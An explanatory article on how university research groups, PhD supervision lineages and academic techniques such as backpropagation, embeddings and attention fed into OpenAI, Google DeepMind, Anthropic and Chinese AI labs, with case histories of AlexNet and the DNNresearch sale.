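# How university research and PhD training shaped the frontier AI labs

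## What does it mean to say that an AI lab has academic roots?

Artificial intelligence was a university subject for decades before it became a large industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies behind several of the best-known AI systems of the 2020s, recruited many of their researchers from university departments, and the techniques they use were partly developed in those departments. Saying that such a company has academic roots means that something now at work in it, such as a person, an algorithm or a way of running experiments, came from a university, and that documents show how it got there. Some ideas that outsiders take for academic came from small research institutes unaffiliated with any university, and the companies developed others themselves.

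### Frontier labs and the systems they build

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. They compete with Meta and with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI. The rankings change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Google's models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which largely explains why no university is among these labs.

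Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many small calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it and passes a number on, and every connection between units has a strength, or "weight". Software sets the weights during training. It shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output was, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In a network for images, the early layers come to pick out edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into objects and faces. Interpretability is research on what such internal parts represent and compute.

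A language model is a neural network for text. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI, describes it as a system that predicts the next word in a sequence based on its training data. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network weigh which parts of the input matter most for the word it is processing. The first and largest stage of training, on text from across the internet, produces a model that can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow requests, so developers then train it further.

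Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. When a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming, the reward comes from checking the answer. Helpfulness and tact cannot be checked this way, so developers ask people to judge the model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

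Capability work is research that makes AI systems able to do more. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, and alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A system that does what its user intends can still be dangerous, for example if it helps a terrorist build a weapon. It is unsettled whose intentions should count, and Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

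### How academic training works

A research career usually begins with a PhD, in which a student spends several years doing original research under a professor and defends it in a dissertation. The professor is called the student's supervisor, or adviser in American usage. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* (2026), a study of mathematicians' academic family trees, traces this arrangement to nineteenth-century Germany and the reform of the Prussian universities. After the PhD, many researchers take a postdoc, a temporary research post in another senior researcher's group, before seeking a professorship or leaving for industry.

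A professor can work for a company without resigning from the university. In a joint appointment, the professor divides the week between the two employers. The University of Michigan's *CoE policy on Leave of Absence and Reduced Appointment* (2024) lets an engineering professor reduce the university post to between 20% and 80% of full time, for up to a year at a time. A professor on industrial leave steps back further, working at the company while keeping the university post. Under the University of Chicago's version, called "entrepreneurial leave", the professor stops teaching, normally for one year with the possibility of more, but remains a university employee. Chicago expects the professor to arrange with the dean or department chair how graduate students will be advised during the leave.

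In the years before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research division let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, according to Fortune (2025). Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer, but it still happens. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March 2026 on academic leave, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

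Students carry their supervisor's problems and methods with them partly for practical reasons. The supervisor often proposes the first problem and pays for the work out of a grant for that problem, and the group's code and data are already available. Over several years the student also absorbs a sense of what counts as a good question and a convincing result, and keeps it after graduating.

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) provide some statistical evidence for this in *The Longevity of Innovation*, which measures how fast scientists spread into new fields over a career. The number of fields a scientist has published in grows roughly as N^β, where N is their number of papers and a higher β means a faster spread. Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so a hundredfold increase in papers goes with about a 28-fold increase in fields. For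 the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, whose β was 0.23, the same increase in papers goes with only about a threefold increase in fields. Among 87,840 scientists whose supervisors are on record, students tended to resemble their supervisors in β, but the resemblance was weaker for students who arrived later in a supervisor's career. Scientists in general also stayed attached to literature they had met early in their careers, though this attachment was weaker among wide-ranging scientists than among specialists.

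These figures do not prove that supervisors cause the similarity. Students pick supervisors whose way of working already appeals to them, and β measures breadth, not the choice of problem. An earlier study looked more directly at the content of research by following topics down adviser lineages in mathematics. *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (2026) cites that study and examines whether prose style spreads by a similar mechanism. Advisers also pass on contacts. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) looked at graduates who later wrote papers with their adviser's co-authors, without the adviser's involvement. In mathematics and computing, this was more likely for students of late-career advisers than of early-career ones, with an estimated ratio of 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43).

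### What can pass from a university to a company

People are the easiest to trace because they leave employment records. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre in Chicago, treats the sale as the beginning of a wider shift of AI research towards large firms.

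Ideas can spread between universities and companies without anyone changing jobs. People in companies can learn about a technique, or a worry stated precisely enough for others to work on, from papers and talks. Academics also read what companies publish.

Working methods are harder to trace. They include testing every new system on the same public task as competing systems, removing one component at a time to learn which one mattered, and circulating a paper before a journal has accepted it. Researchers seldom write down where they learned these habits, so the evidence that they came from universities is mostly personal recollection.

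Shared tools are the most tangible of the four. They include datasets, which are collections of examples for training or testing, and benchmarks, which are standard tests that let different groups compare their systems on a fixed set of tasks. They also include software. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* credits laboratories at Berkeley with Spark and Ray, two programs for spreading heavy computation over many machines.

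A company can take one of these without the others, so they are worth distinguishing. It can run Ray without employing anybody from Berkeley. It can also hire a professor whose old research has little to do with how its models work. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that since May 2026 Google and Anthropic have hired three economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, to study the effect of AI on jobs. These academic hires bring the methods of economics to the companies, but they are not evidence of where Gemini or Claude came from.

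### Resemblance and descent

Two pieces of work can look alike without either descending from the other. Both may draw on a third source, or two groups may have run into the same problem and found the same way out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described something very close to a language model decades before the first GPT, as Burden et al. point out. The likeness alone does not make GPT a descendant of Shannon's work; a chain of citations from one to the other would. (Shannon was at Bell Telephone Laboratories at the time, so this particular trail would end at a company in any case.)

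A lineage is a documented line of descent from earlier work. Establishing one requires a citation in the later work, an author who took part in both, a supervision link, or testimony from the people involved.

All of these kinds of evidence can mislead. Authors cite out of courtesy or to satisfy a reviewer, as well as to acknowledge work they relied on. A shared author shows that the knowledge was available, but not which part of it mattered. Supervision records are less reliable than they look. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* warns that Wikidata records very different arrangements under a single mentor-student relation. *The Nobel Family* (2023), which reconstructs the academic ancestry of all Nobel laureates, notes that in recent times too, the formal adviser may not be the person who did the teaching, and that in some universities a whole group trains each student. Its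 main source, AcademicTree, which also supplied Lin and colleagues' supervisor data, is a wiki with uneven coverage. Testimony can mislead because people like to talk about their mentors and may recall a famous one more readily than an obscure one.

A supervision link is therefore good evidence of where a person learned to do research, but rather weak evidence of where a particular technique came from. A citation or an explicit acknowledgement is stronger evidence of a technique's origin. Even when the lineage is well established, the company might have developed the same technique without it.

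### Three places of origin

Work that reached the frontier labs began in universities, in companies or in independent institutes, which are research bodies that are neither companies nor parts of universities. The distinction matters most for AI safety, where work done outside companies is easily mistaken for university work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, founded the independent Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. The two men worked on closely related questions, but only Bostrom's institute was academic in the sense of belonging to a university. Much early safety writing came from independent institutes like Yudkowsky's or from the online communities that grew up in the same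 years.

Companies originate ideas too. The transformer comes from a 2017 paper by researchers at Google, "Attention Is All You Need". One of them, Noam Shazeer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The expertise OpenAI gained by hiring him came largely from another company, so it would be a mistake to count it as an academic root.

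The sensible rule is to credit a piece of work to the institution that employed its authors when they wrote it, or to both institutions if there were two. This is still awkward in some cases. Yoshua Bengio signs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with three affiliations: the Université de Montréal, the Quebec AI institute Mila, and the non-profit LawZero. Committees also mix universities, independent bodies and industry. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes professors from Berkeley and Tsinghua, members from two independent bodies (the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI), and one member from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

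### Timeline, 1986–2026

- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's weights.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI.
- 2005: Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman start DeepMind in London.
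- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2013: Google buys the start-up from Hinton's laboratory.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, and Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: OpenAI begins as a non-profit organisation.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer; researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish a joint paper on learning from human preferences.
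- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, the point from which Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, date growing concern in universities about a brain drain.
- 2024: Hinton shares the Nobel Prize in Physics; Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind share the prize in Chemistry.
- 2026: Professors from Stanford and the University of Illinois join Meta, while Jumper leaves Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

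## How did university research groups become company labs?

Most of the early researchers at the frontier labs came from a few university groups that had been exchanging students and postdocs for years. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto became the best known. Its members built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off a hiring race among large companies. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, later co-founded OpenAI.

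### The Toronto group and its Canadian patron

Hinton did not take after his PhD supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins. In a podcast interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, he recalled going to Edinburgh because Longuet-Higgins had published interesting work there on neural networks. At about the time Hinton arrived, Longuet-Higgins switched to symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit symbols and rules, and then spent five years urging Hinton to do the same. Hinton refused, and he found a friendlier group as a postdoc in San Diego, where he met David Rumelhart, his future co-author on the 1986 backpropagation paper.

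In 1987 Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had offered him a fellowship. CIFAR funds researchers at different universities to work on a shared problem while they keep their posts. When Hinton moved, neural networks were unfashionable and money for them came and went, according to Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Hinton later told the BBC that other people thought his approach was silly in those years, while approaches he thought were silly did well.

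In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and several colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It cost about $10 million over ten years, and Hinton directed it for nearly all of that time. The early members included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Nando de Freitas. From 2005 the programme ran a week-long summer school. It began with 28 students and has since taught more than 2,700, by Sandusky's count.

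Researchers dispute how much credit the programme deserves. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that a group brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Switzerland, replied in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that this was misleading. He argued that other researchers had used deep networks for decades and that the review left out closely related work funded by other bodies. Both sides were writing about their own role in this history, and Sandusky's article is CIFAR's account of itself.

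Schmidhuber's objection concerns who developed the methods, but the programme's effect on company staffing is easier to establish. By 2015, as The Conversation noted, Hinton was at Google, LeCun led AI research at Facebook, Ng headed research at the Chinese search company Baidu, and de Freitas had joined Google DeepMind. *Mr. Robot*, Onstad's (2018) profile of Hinton, ran under a headline that described the AI stars of Google, Facebook and Apple as his students, which is slightly inaccurate. Salakhutdinov, who ran AI research at Apple, did take his PhD under Hinton, but LeCun earned his in Paris and then spent about a year in Toronto as a postdoc.

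### AlexNet

The contest that made the Toronto group famous was also a university project. Fei-Fei Li's group, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, had assembled ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. For the annual contest, each team trained a system on about 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 categories. The system then made five guesses about each new picture, and the organisers counted an error if none was right.

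LeCun, by then a professor at New York University, realised that a neural network could win the ImageNet image-recognition competition. According to Hinton, he tried to interest the students and postdocs in his laboratory, but they all declined. In Toronto, Sutskever reached the same conclusion and wanted a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to work on it. Krizhevsky already had a network that recognised very small images. Hinton bought him two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that are also good at the arithmetic of neural networks, and Krizhevsky ran them in his bedroom.

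Hinton says Sutskever was convinced the network was worth building and helped design it, while Krizhevsky wrote faster code for it than anyone else had managed. As he told the Computer History Museum, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". He says his own ideas included a simpler kind of unit and training on large patches cut from different positions in each picture, so that the network learned to ignore small shifts. He also contributed dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. He thinks dropout alone improved the result by about one percentage point.

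AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the outputs of seven networks, two of them trained on additional ImageNet images. Without those two, the error rate was 16.4%, which would still have won easily.

According to the museum, few machine learning researchers had used neural networks before this, and almost all did afterwards. Hinton remembers two of his most vigorous critics, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, conceding the point at once. Within about a year, Zisserman's group at Oxford was building better networks than Toronto's.

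The companies had seen neural networks succeed before AlexNet. In 2009 Hinton's group showed that a neural network could slightly outperform the best existing technology at one part of speech recognition, and the speech teams at IBM, Microsoft and Google then changed their methods. Hinton believes AlexNet mattered to them mainly as a second success in a different field, because it suggested that the technique would work for perception in general.

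### The auction at Lake Tahoe

Companies began asking to hire Hinton, fund him or buy whatever he had. He had no idea what it was worth, so Craig Boutilier, a Toronto colleague who studied auctions, suggested holding one. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed DNNresearch, a company with no products, in order to sell it. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a later talk by Hinton, they did this because a buyer pays roughly ten times as much for a company as an employer pays in salary.

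The auction took place in December 2012 in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main annual conference. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up. Each new bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that the companies bid by email and had an hour to respond to each new bid. DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, dropped out early.

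The three sellers stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. Hinton told Mitchell that none of them could imagine a use for more money, and by then they cared more about whom they would work with. Hinton had spent the summer of 2012 at Google with Jeff Dean, one of its senior engineers, and had enjoyed it. He was also unable to fly at the time, which counted against Baidu. Google also offered computing power, which MIT Technology Review says it pitched to Hinton as a chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

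*Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Google did not disclose the price when it announced its purchase of the three-person company. Hinton and Fortune (2024) both put the price at $44 million, more than four times what CIFAR's programme cost over a decade.

According to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google, and the deal would support the graduate students who stayed at the university. Krizhevsky and Sutskever left for Google, which had already given Hinton's group $600,000.

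They joined Google Brain, a research team that Ng had started in 2011 with Dean and another Google researcher, Greg Corrado. Ng was still a Stanford professor at the time. Google merged the team with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which therefore has roots in Toronto and Stanford as well as in the original London start-up.

### London, Lugano and Alberta

DeepMind is also connected to Toronto through Hinton, who set up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL) between 1998 and 2001, according to CIFAR. The unit studies the brain and machine learning together. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there as postdocs about a decade later, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

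Hassabis designed video games and then ran his own studio before he started a PhD in neuroscience. He completed his thesis, on memory, at UCL in 2009 under Eleanor Maguire. His ambition to build an intelligent machine seems to predate his academic training. A review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis (tianpan.co, 2026) presents his career as a lifelong attempt to explain consciousness and the universe, and to find out whether a machine could help.

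Before coming to UCL, Legg was in Lugano, where he worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute attached to two universities, and took his doctorate at one of them, the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI). His thesis, on what it would mean for a machine to be extremely intelligent, lists Marcus Hutter as supervisor. USI's announcement, *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), does not mention Hutter and calls Legg a former student of Schmidhuber, IDSIA's scientific director. Both descriptions are defensible, since Hutter worked at Schmidhuber's institute, but Hutter deserves more credit for the ideas in the thesis, which builds on his mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent. Three more early DeepMind researchers, Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul, had also belonged to Schmidhuber's group.

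Reinforcement learning reached DeepMind partly through David Silver, a friend of Hassabis from Cambridge who had helped found the games studio. Silver left games for a PhD at the University of Alberta, where Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, supervised him with Martin Müller. His 2009 thesis applied reinforcement learning to the board game Go. He then took a post at UCL, advised DeepMind from its early days and joined it full-time in 2013.

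That year DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Of the paper's seven authors, Volodymyr Mnih had trained under Hinton, Koray Kavukcuoglu under LeCun, Silver under Sutton, and Graves and Wierstra under Schmidhuber. The program combined a deep neural network with reinforcement learning, the specialities of groups that had until then worked largely apart. Any of those universities could have attempted it, but DeepMind employed people from all four groups to work together on a single task.

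Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Facebook had also shown interest. Reported prices vary widely, from around $500 million (USI) to £400 million, then about $650 million (The Conversation). Later that year Google bought two small Oxford companies for DeepMind. De Freitas and his colleagues came with one, and the other belonged to Zisserman and two younger researchers, Karen Simonyan and Max Jaderberg. Zisserman, who had conceded to Hinton two years earlier, now worked for the same company as Hinton and kept his Oxford chair.

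### OpenAI's founding researchers

OpenAI was founded by individuals, several of whom had only recently left graduate school. Its December 2015 announcement named nine founding members besides the two co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Six of the nine had a doctorate or were working towards one.

| Founding researcher | University of the doctorate | Supervisor | Position in December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
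| Ilya Sutskever | Toronto | Geoffrey Hinton | Finished in 2013, then worked at Google |
| Andrej Karpathy | Stanford | Fei-Fei Li | At the end of the PhD |
| John Schulman | California, Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel | Finished in 2016 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | New York University | Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun | Finished in 2016 |
| Durk Kingma | Amsterdam | Max Welling | Finished in 2017 |
| Trevor Blackwell | Harvard | H. T. Kung | Finished in the 1990s, then worked in start-ups |

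Of these six supervisors, Hinton, LeCun and Welling had been in CIFAR's programme, and Li had created ImageNet. Only Blackwell, who had trained in computer networking and later built robots, came from outside that circle.

OpenAI had more ties to Berkeley than the table shows. Abbeel, a professor who used reinforcement learning to control robots, had been a doctoral student of Ng at Stanford. He was one of OpenAI's five original advisers, along with Bengio, Sergey Levine, who had been a postdoc in Abbeel's group, and Alan Kay and Vishal Sikka, computer scientists who had spent much of their careers in industry. Abbeel also worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, as did some of his students. He left with three younger colleagues to start a robotics company, so the Berkeley group did not become a permanent part of OpenAI.

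Metz reported in *Wired* in 2016 that when Greg Brockman, an engineer, set out to recruit for OpenAI, he went to Bengio. Bengio did not want to leave Montréal, but he drew up a list of the best researchers in the field, and Brockman worked from it. Brockman had no research reputation of his own, so he relied on a professor's judgement of who was good, and OpenAI benefited from it without having to hire the professor.

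### Anthropic's physicists

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI before they left to start the company in 2021. Much of their earlier academic training was in physics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote a Princeton thesis on recording the activity of many nerve cells at once, then did a postdoc at Stanford's medical school. He moved into AI in 2014 at Baidu's California lab, under Ng. Jared Kaplan earned a PhD in theoretical physics at Harvard and was a professor at Johns Hopkins University when he began working with OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, also a theoretical physicist by background, earned his doctorate at Stanford.

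None of the three had an AI professor as doctoral supervisor, so a family tree of machine learning supervisors and students would leave them out. They may have brought a way of working from physics. In 2020 Kaplan and McCandlish led an OpenAI paper showing that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Physicists routinely measure a complicated system at many sizes and look for a simple law, so the habit plausibly carried over, though engineers fit curves too.

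Several other founders had no doctorate. Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, had a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had worked at start-ups. Chris Olah, whose interpretability work became one of the company's main research programmes, left the University of Toronto as an undergraduate and never earned a degree. Ben Mann had been a software engineer at Google. Daniela Amodei had studied English literature and worked at the payments company Stripe, and Jack Clark had been a technology journalist.

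Anthropic is the weakest example of a lab that grew directly out of a university group. Its founders had learned to train large models at OpenAI, and by 2021 they could hardly have learned this at a university, because none was training models of that size.

### Tsinghua, Moonshot and DeepSeek

Zhipu AI has the clearest university origin of the Chinese labs. Researchers from the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019 to commercialise the group's work. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, became its scientific leader, and Zhang Peng, who earned his doctorate at Tsinghua, became its chief executive. Tsinghua and Zhipu staff jointly developed GLM-130B, a 2022 large language model that began the line the company still sells.

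Moonshot, founded in 2023, has academic roots at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua, where he worked with Tang, and his co-founders Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin also graduated from there. Yang then took a PhD at Carnegie Mellon under William Cohen and Salakhutdinov. Salakhutdinov had been Hinton's student, which makes the founder of one of China's leading labs Hinton's academic grandson. This lineage reflects Yang's research training, but it is not enough to treat Moonshot's models as a product of Canadian research.

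DeepSeek followed neither pattern. Liang Wenfeng, who has a master's degree in engineering from Zhejiang University, started it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. Liang has said in interviews that he prefers to hire recent graduates of Chinese universities, and research on the staff supports this. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever held a position at an American institution. This count gives junior contributors the same weight as the model's designer, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese labs depend on people trained in the United States. DeepSeek has drawn heavily on universities, but mostly on Chinese ones and across many departments.

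### Buying a group, founding a company, hiring a professor

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) groups the DNNresearch sale with LeCun's move to Facebook and Li's leave from Stanford to work at Google Cloud. In all three cases a professor joined a company, but the cases differ in how much of the research group came too.

When Google bought DNNresearch, it got the team that had built AlexNet, along with their code and habits of collaboration. Its purchase of DeepMind did the same on a larger scale. Buying a group was also quick, which mattered to companies that thought they were falling behind. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, describes American companies buying start-ups after 2013 to hire Canadian students and professors. A university could lose a whole line of research at once, though Toronto kept part of Hinton's time.

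A company that hired a single professor gained more from the professor's reputation than from the existing research group. Facebook announced LeCun's appointment in December 2013 at an annual conference for researchers in the field, according to the blog Marginally Interesting (2014). LeCun kept a part-time post at New York University. He had to recruit for the new laboratory he directed at Facebook, so his standing among young researchers was a large part of what the company was paying for.

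Apart from Sutskever, recent PhDs who founded a company had no ready-made group or famous name. They had up-to-date skills and few commitments, and could choose colleagues from several universities, but they had to get almost everything else from outside. Krizhevsky had needed two graphics cards for training, but OpenAI's founders needed donors before they could train anything.

A professor's group can also become a company without being bought, as happened with Zhipu. The university remained a partner and a source of staff. The lineage is easiest to trace in cases like this because the same people publish papers for both institutions.

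### What founders without academic careers supplied

Money is the most obvious contribution. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the AI race at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, was a guest. Five months later Musk and Altman launched OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, with $1 billion in pledges from themselves and other backers. OpenAI stated in 2024 that the non-profit had received much less than that, with under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. That was still enough to offer young researchers an alternative to Google and Facebook, which no university department could have done at the salaries then on offer.

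Engineering is harder to separate from research. Brockman had left Harvard and MIT without a degree and had been Stripe's chief technology officer. Two other founding members of OpenAI, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata, were software engineers with industry experience. University research groups tend to write code for one paper and then abandon it. A lab that trains one model on thousands of processors for weeks needs software that keeps running when some of them fail, and people from technology companies had built such systems before. Dean, who had a doctorate in computer science but had spent nearly his whole career in industry, built them for Google Brain.

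Some founders who were not researchers also helped run the companies. Suleyman, who had dropped out of Oxford and helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, ran much of DeepMind's business side and its health care work. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei took charge of operations as president, and Clark led policy.

Liang supplied DeepSeek with both money and hardware. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia processors for its own AI work before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022, so DeepSeek's young graduates started with more computing power than almost any university could have given them.

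## Which techniques in today's models began in universities, and which in companies?

Universities trained most of the labs' founding researchers, but the techniques inside a language model came from both universities and companies. Academics wrote most of the founding papers up to about 2014. Since 2017, company researchers have written most of them, with some important exceptions.

### Backpropagation and next-word prediction

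Backpropagation calculates how much each of a network's weights contributed to the error by working back from the output through the layers and multiplying the effects along the way. Suppose a small increase in a weight raises the output of a unit in the middle of the network by twice as much, and an increase in that output raises the error by three times as much. The error then rises by 2 × 3 = 6 times the increase in the weight, so the software lowers the weight a little. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the best-known account in 1986. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, place that work at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon. Other researchers had derived versions of the method earlier.

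Before 2003 most language models predicted the next word by counting how often each word had followed the one or two words before it. Counting fails for longer contexts because almost every long sequence is new. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 different sequences of ten words.

In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal gave each word its own list of numbers, now called an embedding, and trained these numbers along with a neural network's weights. Words with similar uses ended up with similar numbers. A network trained on a sentence about a cat could therefore assign a sensible probability to the same sentence about a dog.

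*A History of Large Language Models*, an essay on the academic research behind current systems, finds almost no conceptual difference between how the Montreal group trained its model and how companies train frontier models. Both predict the next word from earlier ones and learn by backpropagation. The Montreal model was slow because every prediction required a score for every word in the vocabulary, so word counting remained the practical choice for most of the next decade. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google removed the network's hidden layer and used shortcuts to score words. One shortcut, a 2005 idea that Bengio had helped develop, replaces a million scores with about 20 yes-or-no choices. Google's program, word2vec, was not a full language model, but it learned good embeddings from very large collections of text.

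### Attention, step by step

Researchers next applied neural networks to whole sentences, mainly for translation. In 2013 and 2014, groups at Oxford, Montreal and Google built systems in which an encoder network turned the source sentence into a single list of numbers and a decoder network produced the translation from that list. Most of these networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary after each word. The list was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one, and the translations of long sentences were poor.

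*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this bottleneck. The paper lists Dzmitry Bahdanau at Jacobs University Bremen and the other two at Montréal. The model's encoder keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for every source word. Before the decoder produces a word, it mixes these vectors in proportions calculated for that word, which is called attention.

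A decoder translating "the man slept" into French must first choose among several words for "the". The right one is *l'*, because *homme* begins with a silent h, so the decoder needs information from "man" as well as from "the". The numbers in this example are invented, and real vectors have hundreds of entries.

A small network first scores each source word using the decoder's current state and the word's vector. The software then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by the total to get weights that add up to 1. Together, these two operations are the softmax function. Finally, the software multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds up the results.

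| Source word | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Word's vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| man | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| slept | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.76, 0.33) |

The mixture, (0.76, 0.33), comes mostly from "the" but includes a good deal of "man". For target word i, the mixture is c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where h_j is the vector of source word j and α_ij is its weight. The decoder uses the mixture to choose a French word, then repeats the procedure with new scores for the next one. Backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which English word corresponds to which French one.

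Bahdanau and colleagues compared translation systems by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Their network scored 17.8 without attention, 26.8 with it, and 28.5 with attention and longer training. Moses, an established program that assembled translations from stored phrases, scored 33.3. The networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words per language. Attention brought neural translation roughly level with Moses only on sentences made up entirely of those words, where the longer-trained attention model scored 36.2 and Moses scored 35.6.

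### What the transformer kept and what it changed

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Six of its eight authors listed Google as their affiliation. Aidan Gomez listed the University of Toronto and Illia Polosukhin listed no affiliation, but both had done the work at Google, so it is a company paper.

The transformer kept the scores, softmax and weighted sum shown in the table. It also kept the encoder, decoder and embeddings, and it still generated one word at a time from the words already produced. In one of the three places where the transformer uses attention, the decoder draws on the encoder's vectors as in the 2014 system. The Google team cited the 2014 Montreal paper for this.

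The transformer's largest change was to drop recurrence and rely on self-attention, which updates each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of words in the same sentence. Earlier researchers had used self-attention alongside recurrent networks, and Vaswani and colleagues believed they were the first to build such a system from it alone. A recurrent network needs 50 consecutive steps to process a 50-word sentence, while a self-attention layer processes all 50 positions at once, which suits GPUs. Information also passes between any two words in one step. The drawback is that self-attention computes a score for every pair of words, so the number of scores grows with the square of the length, from 2,500 for 50 words to 250,000 for 500.

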